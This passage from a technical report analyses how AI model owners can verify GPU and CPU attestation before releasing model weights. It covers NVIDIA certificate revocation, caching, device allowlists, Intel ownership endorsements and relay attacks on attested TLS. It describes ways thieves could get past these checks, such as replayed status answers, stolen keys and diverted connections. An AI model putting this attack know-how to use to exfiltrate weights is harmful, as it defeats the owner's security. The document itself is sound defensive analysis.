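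The nonce prevents an attacker who controls the network from saving a "good" response and replaying it after NVIDIA revokes the certificate. Without the nonce, the replay would work until the saved response expired, which in NVIDIA's sample is 24 hours after the service issued it. That sample appears to concern a manifest certificate, and NVIDIA gives no separate figure for device certificates.

The sample also includes the certificate for the key that signs the status responses. It was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, and carries a standard marking that tells verifiers not to check whether it has itself been revoked. This prevents an endless series of lookups, but someone who stole the signing key and could intercept a verifier's requests could answer "good" for revoked certificates under the same authority until the signing certificate expired.

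NVIDIA's example command for trying the service by hand omits the nonce and skips verification of the response. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a production verifier with the same options would accept a false response from anyone on the network.

### Holds, skipped checks and saved answers

The defaults in NVIDIA's verification software are strict. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* requires a "good" status and a matching nonce. But a model owner can relax several of the checks:

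| Check | Strict setting | What happens if the owner relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness of the answer | The nonces must match | An attacker can replay a "good" answer until it expires |
| Certificates on hold | The verifier rejects them | A certificate that NVIDIA has suspended passes |
| Saved answers | The verifier asks NVIDIA each time | A certificate can pass for some time after NVIDIA revokes it |

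A certificate hold is a revocation that the issuer can later withdraw. If NVIDIA suspected that a GPU's key had leaked, it could put a hold on the GPU's certificate while it investigated, then restore the certificate or revoke it permanently.

NVIDIA's command-line tool has an option, off by default, to continue when a certificate is on hold. The PyPI documentation for NVIDIA's Python software describes a similar setting for the certificates in manifest files. That setting is easier to defend, because if NVIDIA suspended a driver version over a minor flaw, an operator might need a few days to install another. Accepting a suspended device certificate would be much riskier, because it might be on hold due to a stolen key.

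The attestation result includes a warning if a certificate is on hold. But for servers with several GPUs, Intel tells customers that the main value to check is a single overall result, "true" or "false". A model owner who enables the hold option and checks only that value could miss the warning.

Users can also turn off the freshness check in at least one version of the Python software. A copy of the documentation published by the software-security company Socket lists a function that reports whether the user has disabled the nonce in status requests.

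Saving answers reduces the number of requests to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* keeps each answer until the user's chosen lifetime ends or the answer expires, whichever comes first. If device certificates follow the sample, an answer is kept for only one day, even if the user sets a lifetime of thirty days. This limit is an advantage over the bot's verification tool, which kept using an old list after Intel had replaced it.

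A saved answer can only contain the nonce from the original request, so it will not match the nonce in a later one. NVIDIA's description does not cover how the software handles this mismatch. Either the software checks the nonce once, when it saves the answer, or the model owner has to turn the check off.

NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, a local installation for very large sites and those with no internet connection. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes how it stores manifests and certificate statuses on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. Until an isolated site imports new statuses, its verifier cannot detect a new revocation.

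If the site's operator is the suspected thief, the model owner should not rely on the operator's cache. The operator couldn't forge a "good" answer without NVIDIA's signing key, but could delay updates and keep using old answers until they expired. The model owner can avoid this by running the verifier on its own premises and contacting NVIDIA directly.

According to the IETF page on NVIDIA's manifest service, the service's responses contain no caching instructions, so each verifier chooses how long to keep a manifest. A verifier that saves a manifest for months should still check the status of the manifest's certificate before each use.

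### What happens when the service is unavailable

An attacker who cannot forge an answer from the status service also cannot make NVIDIA's verifier skip the status check by blocking its connection. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the verifier retries after a network error and, if the problem persists, abandons the check and returns an error code.

NVIDIA's 2026 design for protecting proprietary models follows the same rule. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* treats missing or expired revocation data as a verification failure, which must make attestation fail before the broker releases a key. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lets a site use a local cache but tells the installer to test that expired data stops the process.

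Intel's combined attestation service returns no result for either device if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. If NVIDIA responds slowly, the verifier's nonce may expire before the check finishes, so Intel recommends that applications retry. Intel's optional local verifier still needs NVIDIA's certificate statuses, and as of June 2026 Intel was still improving how it handles errors.

This strictness makes NVIDIA's service a dependency for every new server. An outage wouldn't erase weights already on a running VM, but it could stop operators from starting replacements. Routine changes to the service can also cause trouble. In August 2025 NVIDIA made a change to how verifiers log in to the status service that was incompatible with older software. NVIDIA also announced that its attestation services would require access keys from 15 August 2025. In its June 2026 documentation, Intel still treats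 the key for NVIDIA's attestation service as optional, but warns that NVIDIA may restrict requests without one.

An operator whose paying customers are waiting has a strong reason to relax the checks during an outage, but the model owner bears the loss if that leads to a theft. The owner should therefore control the verifier's settings.

### No documented repair for a leaked GPU key

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for Python users recommends that the owner of a GPU with a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If NVIDIA has revoked a driver or VBIOS manifest, the owner only has to switch to another version. NVIDIA's public attestation guides don't describe a procedure for giving a GPU a new identity key.

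This is expected, because the H100's key is fixed in fuses during manufacture. A certificate authority can sign a new certificate for an old key, but that does not help when somebody else has the key. NVIDIA may have an unpublished factory procedure for replacing keys, or spare fuses for a second key. Until it documents either, a model owner should assume that a GPU whose key has leaked can never again be used for confidential computing.

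The GPU would still work, and its owner could presumably run ordinary workloads on it or sell it to somebody who does not need attestation. But an honest buyer of a second-hand H100 could lose the GPU's confidential mode because of something a previous owner did years earlier. Checking the certificate before buying would reveal a past revocation, but a "good" status shows only that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate so far.

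### A worked example with 100,000 GPUs

Suppose that a verifier accepts any of 100,000 H100s, and that one of their identity keys leaks. The key remains useful to a thief for

*E* = *D* + *P* + *C*,

where *D* is the time until somebody detects the misuse, *P* is the time NVIDIA takes to confirm the leak and publish a revocation, and *C* is the longest time for which a verifier uses a saved status. The three periods follow one another, beginning with the thief's first use of the key.

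The table assumes *P* is twelve days, the interval between the publication of TEE.fail and Intel's new list. NVIDIA might be faster or slower. The other figures are also assumptions.

| Case | Detection | Publication | Cache | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief runs a public bot | 0 days | 12 days | 1 day | 13 days |
| The thief uses the key once a week, and somebody notices after two months | 60 days | 12 days | 1 day | 73 days |
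| The same thief, but the verifier saves a revocation list for a month | 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 102 days |
| The thief uses the key once, and nobody notices | Never | Never | Irrelevant | Unlimited |

In the second case, the thief could steal about ten models before revocation took effect. Checking every status live instead of saving it for a day would shorten the exposure from 73 days to 72. Detecting the thief after 30 days instead of 60 would shorten it to 43.

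A month-long cache is a bad idea, but reducing the cache lifetime below a day gains little, because most of the exposure comes from the time before anyone detects the compromised key. In the last case, it hardly matters that the key remains usable, because the thief already has the weights.

### How many good GPUs each revocation disables

NVIDIA can respond to a leak in several ways, some of which disable many GPUs whose keys are still secure. To compare them, suppose that 40% of the 100,000 GPUs use the same driver version, and that four provisioner authorities each certified a quarter of the fleet.

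| Response | Uncompromised GPUs disabled | How they recover |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one device certificate | 0 | Not needed |
| Withdraw one driver manifest | 40,000 | Their operators install another driver version |
| Revoke one provisioner CA | 25,000, or 24,999 if one of them has a leaked key | NVIDIA certifies them again under a new authority |

When one identity key is stolen, the right response is to revoke that device's certificate, which disables that GPU without affecting the other 99,999.

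Withdrawing a manifest helps when the listed firmware or driver has a flaw. If attackers could use that flaw to extract keys, the withdrawal would push operators to install a corrected version before more keys leaked. It would not stop a thief who already had an identity key, because he could sign a report listing a version that NVIDIA still approves.

NVIDIA would need to revoke a provisioner CA if someone stole the CA's signing key, or if a factory breach exposed device keys and nobody could tell which ones. NVIDIA's certificate list for one of its switch trays gives some support to the assumption of four CAs. It contains four at this level, numbered 1, 2, 10 and 17, though the gaps suggest there may be more. NVIDIA has not published how H100s are divided among CAs. If a single CA had certified the whole fleet, revoking it would disable all 100,000 GPUs.

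Microsoft describes the same difference in its certificate service for internet-connected devices. Revoking one device's certificate does not affect the others, but revoking the issuing authority affects every device it certified. The service then creates a replacement authority, and the devices can obtain new certificates.

Recertifying GPUs could be slower. Even if only the CA's key had leaked, and NVIDIA could therefore recertify the GPUs' existing keys, the new certificates would still have to reach the verifiers. That would be easy if verifiers can download them from NVIDIA, as Nertney's white paper suggests, but harder if each GPU has to supply its own copy. NVIDIA has not published a plan for either case.

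An operator could prepare by issuing its own certificates for its devices. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, lists protection against a compromised vendor authority as one reason to do so. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card accepts such certificates, but NVIDIA has not documented this feature for the H100.

The status service is a poor substitute for revoking a CA whose key has been stolen. It might return "unknown" for a GPU that NVIDIA never made, and the default policy would then reject that GPU. But the status request identifies a certificate only by its issuer and serial number, so a thief with the CA's key could copy the serial number from a real GPU's certificate onto a false one, and the service would return the real GPU's "good" status.

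Good records would reduce the damage from a factory breach. If NVIDIA knew which 1,000 device keys an intruder had copied, it could revoke those 1,000 certificates, which cover 1% of the fleet. If it knew only which authority's GPUs were affected, it would have to disable 25,000 GPUs or leave the intruder with working keys.

### Finding the stolen key

Intel had an unusually easy case in November 2025 because the researchers had published their attack and their bot produced quotes for the public. Each quote led back to one processor's certificate, so a single quote would have been enough to identify the key. A key stolen to obtain model weights would be harder to identify, because the thief would use it as seldom as possible.

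If each use of a stolen key has an independent probability *d* of attracting attention, the chance that nobody has noticed after *n* uses is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If *d* is 1%, a thief who uses the key once has a 99% chance of escaping notice. The chance falls to about 50% after 69 uses and below 1% after 500. A busy public bot quickly reaches that many uses, whereas someone stealing a valuable model may need only one.

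A model owner sees only its own releases, so if the thief approaches a different company each time, each company sees one ordinary-looking attestation. Verifiers query NVIDIA's service about individual certificates, so NVIDIA could notice requests about the same GPU from unrelated companies within a short period. Intel cannot do this because verifiers download its complete list. NVIDIA has not said publicly whether it monitors for this pattern, and cached responses and local installations such as Trust Outpost would hide many of the requests.

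Unusual requests can also have innocent explanations. A cloud company may rent the same GPU to several customers in a day, and each customer's verifier may check its certificate. A monitoring system that examines 100,000 GPUs each month and wrongly flags one in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alerts. If one GPU's identity had been stolen and the system flagged that too, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

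NVIDIA could hardly revoke all 101 certificates permanently, because the owners would have to replace their GPUs. It could put the certificates on hold while it investigated, but this works only if verifiers reject held certificates. If enough model owners choose to accept them, NVIDIA loses its best response to an unconfirmed leak.

Monitoring for stolen keys would also miss attackers who use DDRop or Mior, because they misuse a genuine processor instead of copying its key.

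Intel asks people to report suspected misuse of its keys to its product security team. A model owner who suspects misuse can also act before the chip maker does, by blocking the device's identifier in its own verifier or disabling the model's key at the broker. In NVIDIA's reference design, a server that restarts after the owner disables the model's key can no longer decrypt the model. The design also calls for operators to keep the verifier's decisions and a record of each key release, so investigators can look for earlier uses of the same identity.

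## Tying a report to a known machine and place

Revocation helps only after somebody notices a theft. A model owner can avoid waiting for that by refusing reports from machines it does not already know. The verifier then accepts a report only if

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = true and *device* ∈ *A*,

where *A* is the owner's list of approved devices. Chuang and colleagues suggested lists of this kind after TEE.fail, as a stricter alternative to checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre. Blockchain networks were the first to respond. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or started to. Secret Network, for example, lets servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, while other servers need a place on a list or a vote.

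### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

An ordinary TDX report shows that a processor is genuine but not who owns it. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a separate signed statement that names the owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify how it works:

1. The owner reads the machine's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), an identifier that also appears in its PCK certificate.

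2. The owner, or a company acting for it, signs a statement that this PIID belongs to a named organisation, preferably identified by its internet domain. Each statement covers one machine.

3. The machine produces its usual report, with the PCK certificate attached.

4. The verifier checks the report and the signature on the statement, then compares the two PIIDs. If they match, it adds the owner's name to its result.

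Accepting reports only from processors endorsed by a trusted data-centre company would have stopped the TEE.fail forgery. Intel signed the PIID in the certificate, so a forged report still identifies the processor whose PCK the attacker stole, and a trusted company would not have endorsed that processor.

The model owner has to check who signed the endorsement, because under Intel's rules the verifier passes on the machine owner's name without judging it. Anyone can sign a statement about their own machine, so if the model owner's policy required an endorsement without specifying whose signature to trust, an attacker could endorse his own machine.

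Old endorsements are another weakness, because Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default and the format provides no way to revoke a single one. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and suggest that an issuer use a separate intermediate authority for each fleet, so that it can revoke all of a fleet's endorsements at once. They also recommend an SGX factory reset when a machine changes hands, because the reset creates a new PIID that no old endorsement matches.

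However, the reset does not stop someone who stole the PCK beforehand. The thief can sign a report with the old key and present it with the old certificate and endorsement, all of which still match. A verifier without a list of current endorsements would accept the report until the endorsement expired, Intel revoked the certificate, or a TCB recovery made it outdated.

A reset before the first endorsement is more useful. Sakurai suggests that an organisation could reset a machine when installing it, which is close to the procedure Elod asked Intel about. If the reset also replaces the PCK, a key that a previous owner stole would be linked to a PIID that the organisation never endorsed.

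*Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of Intel's tool, which could only extract identifiers. By July 2026, Bronk and colleagues had listed two open-source tools, one for signing endorsements and one for checking them. The specification is still a draft and covers only SGX and TDX.

In the first half of 2026, the Ritual engineer found that Google Cloud and the hosting companies OVH and OpenMetal signed no such statement for their TDX machines. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, so someone could run it at home and produce a report that looked as if it came from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on its own way to link reports to its machines.

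AMD has a similar mechanism for cloud companies. AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered company and derives from it a signing key called a VLEK, which the processor uses in place of its VCEK. The report then shows whose cloud it came from. Sakurai doubts that AMD's documentation allows other organisations to use this mechanism, so an AI laboratory with its own servers may be unable to use it.

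### Data centre execution assurance

POE identifies the machine's owner but provides no evidence about the host software. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) compares POE with Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol from the Ethereum research company Flashbots that covers both the owner and the host software. DCEA uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a computer started and signs the record. Cloud companies often give each VM a virtual TPM, a program on the host that does the same job.

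The cloud company certifies the TPM's attestation key. The confidential VM includes a hash of that key in its CPU report, and the verifier compares the start-up measurements in the report with those in the TPM's record. If the two came from different machines, the comparison should fail. The verifier also limits the response time, because forwarding the request to a distant machine would cause a noticeable delay. On a server where an untrusted party runs the host software, another Intel feature measures the hypervisor and links the virtual TPM to the physical one.

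DCEA is weaker against an attacker with a stolen PCK, who can forge a CPU report that matches any TPM record. The defence then depends on whether the attacker can get a suitable record from a TPM in a trusted data centre, where they may be able to rent a machine.

Sakurai objects that TPMs have had their own security flaws and that they are slow. A physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds to sign its record, and a virtual one about 300. Half a second hardly matters when a server requests the weights key only once, at start-up, so the security flaws are the stronger objection.

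DCEA was not in general use in the first half of 2026. Azure uses a simpler arrangement in production. Each VM's virtual TPM has certificates that chain to a Microsoft root, which shows that the VM is running in Azure. But the main TDX measurement on Azure covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and the Ritual engineer notes that outsiders cannot match the running copy to the source code Microsoft has published.

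### The Proof of Cloud registry

Some operators cannot or will not sign statements about their machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mostly blockchain companies, keeps a shared registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations. zkVerify (2025), a company that checks cryptographic proofs, announced in December 2025 that it had joined.

The alliance plans three levels of assurance. At the first, people confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor. The second adds DCEA, and the third adds continuous monitoring. In the first half of 2026, only the first level was operating, and the public could not yet search the registry. By September, Sakurai described verifiers as fetching the lists of approved and revoked processors from the alliance's central database. New entries need a majority vote of the members.

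No single company controls the registry, which is useful for a network whose members do not trust one another. But a laboratory that already knows where its servers are gains little from having other companies vote on them.

### Checking a location by network delay

A verifier can also test a claimed location without asking anyone to vouch for it. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so if a reply arrives after a round trip of ρ seconds, the machine can be no further away than

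*r* = ½ × ρ × ⅔*c*.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) applied this to a rented B200. The nearest measuring station received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the GPU within 79 km of that station. Combining measurements from 168 stations placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all eleven false locations tested.

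The operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is good evidence that the device answering is nearby. That device could still be a relay that passes messages to a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay therefore also measured how long each part of the GPU takes to reach its memory, which gives a stable fingerprint of the chip. They distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but did not test whether the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model, which would be necessary in a fleet of H100s.

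This method suits rented GPUs that have no confidential mode. It adds little protection for model weights, because 44 km is too coarse to tell a guarded data centre from a workshop in the next town. An imitation GPU could also replay timings recorded from the real one.

### Listing a laboratory's own devices

A laboratory that owns its servers can record the identity of each device during installation. With Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, an organisation uses its own certificate authority to sign each processor's recorded chip identifier, and the verifier compares the signed identifier with the one in the report or the maker's certificate. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds for TDX. If a machine is compromised, the organisation can remove it without waiting for Intel or AMD to act. The software is a public prototype for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and does not cover GPUs.

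The same approach should work for H100s, since each has its own identity certificate. The owner should list the public key in that certificate, not just the serial number, because a thief with one of NVIDIA's certificate authority keys could copy the serial number. Listing public keys therefore also protects the owner from certificates for GPUs that don't exist. Sakurai lists chip identifiers because CPU attestation keys change with each TCB update, but the H100's identity key never changes.

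The owner needs to list CPUs as well as GPUs, because each list stops attacks that the other can miss:

| Attack | Would a CPU list stop it? | Would a GPU list stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key from an unlisted CPU, with a borrowed GPU report | Yes | Only if the attacker cannot get a report from a listed GPU |
| Stolen key from an unlisted GPU, used on an unlisted server | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen key from an unlisted GPU, used by the operator of a listed server | No | Yes |
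| Stolen key from a listed CPU, with a borrowed GPU report | No | Only if the attacker cannot get a report from a listed GPU |
| DDRop or Mior on a listed server | No | No |

An attacker could get a report from a listed GPU if the list included GPUs that a cloud company rents to the public. The owner can make this harder by recording which GPUs are in which server. The attacker would then need a report from a GPU in the same server as the CPU he was impersonating.

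### How much a list of 1,000 GPUs reduces the risk

With the same illustrative leak probability of 1 in 100,000 per key as before, the chance that at least one of 1,000 listed GPUs leaks its key is

*P* = 1 − (0.99999)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

| Assumption | 1,000 listed GPUs | Any of 100,000 genuine GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks are independent | 1% | 63% |
| There is also a 5% chance of a flaw that exposes every key | 6% | 65% |
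| Thieves already have ten keys, taken at random from the 100,000 | 10% chance that the verifier accepts at least one | Certain |

The list helps most against a thief who takes whichever key is easiest to get. If he extracts the key from a second-hand H100, the laboratory's verifier will reject his forgeries unless that card is still on the list, so the laboratory has to remove GPUs from the list before selling them.

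A list helps less against a flaw that exposes every key, which accounts for most of the 6% in the second row. It also assumes that listed machines are as safe as the rest, which depends on where they are. Suppose that 992 of the 1,000 GPUs are in guarded data centres and the other eight are in a customer's server room, where the risk for each is 1 in 100. The total becomes

*P* = 1 − (0.99999)⁹⁹² × (0.99)⁸ ≈ 8.6%.

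The eight GPUs on the customer's premises account for almost all of it. The Ritual engineer similarly points out that each additional blockchain operator that holds a secret is another place to steal it. A laboratory could reduce the damage by keeping a separate list for each model. A key stolen from the customer's server would then release only the models that the customer had licensed.

The list could also help attackers, because it shows which machines are worth attacking. Bronk and colleagues warn that everyone who receives an endorsement learns who owns the machine. A laboratory that runs its own verifier does not need to publish its list.

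### How Apple enrols its servers

Apple has used controlled enrolment for Private Cloud Compute since 2024. Its announcement that year described the process for servers built with its own chips. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare records from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's Secure Enclave, the security processor in its chip, only after these checks. A user's device will not send data to a server whose certificate it cannot validate.

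A valid certificate therefore indicates that the server passed a physical inspection, whereas an H100's identity certificate shows only that NVIDIA made the GPU. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach cite Apple as a company that controls manufacturing, installation and operation, but note that outsiders cannot independently verify the hardware process, so users have to trust Apple and the observer.

Apple aims to protect users' data on servers that it runs itself. A laboratory that sends weights to a customer's premises could copy the imaging, the seal and the tamper switch, but the server would spend years in a building that the laboratory does not control. Apple's expansion to NVIDIA hardware also adds a supplier, since NVIDIA installs the identity keys in those GPUs.

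### When the connection leads to another machine

A report from a listed machine does not protect a secret that is then sent to a different machine. Many systems use attested TLS, which combines an attestation report with TLS, the encryption protocol that secures websites. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported in July that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found ways to defeat attested TLS. The team tested seven methods of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems.

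SC Media does not clearly separate two attacks that Sakurai keeps apart:

- **Diversion.** Two VMs run the same approved software on different machines. The client intends to reach one of them, but an attacker steers the connection to the other. The report passes because the measurements are identical.

- **Relay.** The attacker opens a connection to a genuine server and obtains a report containing data about that session. He then reuses the data in his own connection with the client and can read the traffic on both sides. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with a high severity rating.

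Sakurai argues that device lists help against both diversion and relay. Diversion is dangerous mainly if the second machine is somewhere the attacker can tap its memory, and a list excludes such machines. For relay, he distinguishes weak designs, which put only a nonce in the report, from stronger ones, which also include the server's certificate. Against the stronger designs, the attacker needs either the attestation key or a private key from inside the TEE. Sakurai assumes the attacker could get one of these only by physical attack, because he does not consider bugs in the VM's own software. That is a large omission for a VM that runs a complicated inference program.

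*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes two ways an attacker can achieve the same result. The attacker can use a live protected machine that the client's policy accepts, or copy the secret that lets a genuine machine receive data and use that secret elsewhere.

Releasing weights is less exposed to a relay than sending prompts, at least in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The broker encrypts the weights key to a public key in the report, so an attacker who only relays the connection gets a message he cannot decrypt. He could still use either route above, diverting the request to an approved VM on a server whose memory he can tap or stealing the private key from the intended VM. A list of devices blocks the first route if his server is not on it. The broker should take the device's identity and the public key from the same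 report, so that an attacker cannot combine a listed machine's identity with his own key.

Sakurai expects that attesting after the TLS handshake would also prevent relays. According to SC Media, an Internet Engineering Task Force working group is using formal verification, which checks a protocol mathematically, as it develops a standard.

### Who the model owner still has to trust

TEEs were supposed to remove the need to trust whoever runs the machine, but endorsements seem to bring that need back. Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues (2025) write that attestation should ideally give cryptographic proof that a workload runs in untampered hardware, free of outside interference. An endorsement replaces part of that proof with a company's assurance. One reader asked the Ritual engineer whether the conclusion was that TEEs do not work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

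The engineer replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has the hardware, and that a large cloud company's endorsement addresses this problem. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that customers already trusted the data centre's physical security but could not check which data centre it was. Their proposal requires the cloud company to protect the hardware and issue correct certificates, but customers still don't need to trust its host software. This is a good answer for weights in a reputable company's data centre. The model owner is still protected from a corrupt administrator or an intruder in the host's software.

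An endorsement does not work for a self-hosted server, because the customer who would sign it is also the suspected thief. Listing the server still usefully keeps out everyone else, but it cannot show that the customer has not tampered with the memory bus.

Insiders and governments are a problem even in a good data centre. DDRop needs only one brief visit by a technician. The Ritual engineer also worries about secret legal orders and points out that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records with a gag order. A demand for records is different from an order to install an interposer, so this number is weak evidence of how often governments would compel an attack on hardware.

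The engineer also speculates that a government could make Intel or AMD hand over keys for particular processors. NVIDIA should be unable to do this if it destroys its copies of the H100's private keys, as it says it does. A government might instead make NVIDIA certify a fake GPU, but a verifier with a list of known public keys would reject it.

Human inspection is expensive, and the Ritual engineer says that checking processors one at a time does not scale. This is a serious obstacle for a public registry with members around the world, but less so for a laboratory, whose staff or contractors have to install every server anyway. Creating a TEE Anchor certificate took at most about 7 milliseconds, so nearly all the effort is in the inspection.

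Keeping the record accurate is harder. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest data-centre operator who removes an endorsed machine from the building. The machine's PIID does not change, so it can keep producing acceptable reports from anywhere until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. With Intel's default, that could take five years. A laboratory could issue endorsements for a few weeks at a time and, if a server goes offline unexpectedly, suspend it until someone has inspected it.

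A thief can also steal the attestation key of a listed device, and the verifier will accept his forgeries just as it would without a list, but he is more likely to be noticed. The laboratory knows where each of its 1,000 GPUs is and when each last requested a key, so a second request from a server that is already running should raise an alarm. If such checks catch half of all misuses, a thief has a 50% chance of escaping notice after one use and about 3% after five. The broker can also hold any unexpected request until a person approves it, which could stop the theft before the broker releases the weights key. However, a customer with a listed server could avoid suspicion by using the stolen key only when the server is due to restart.
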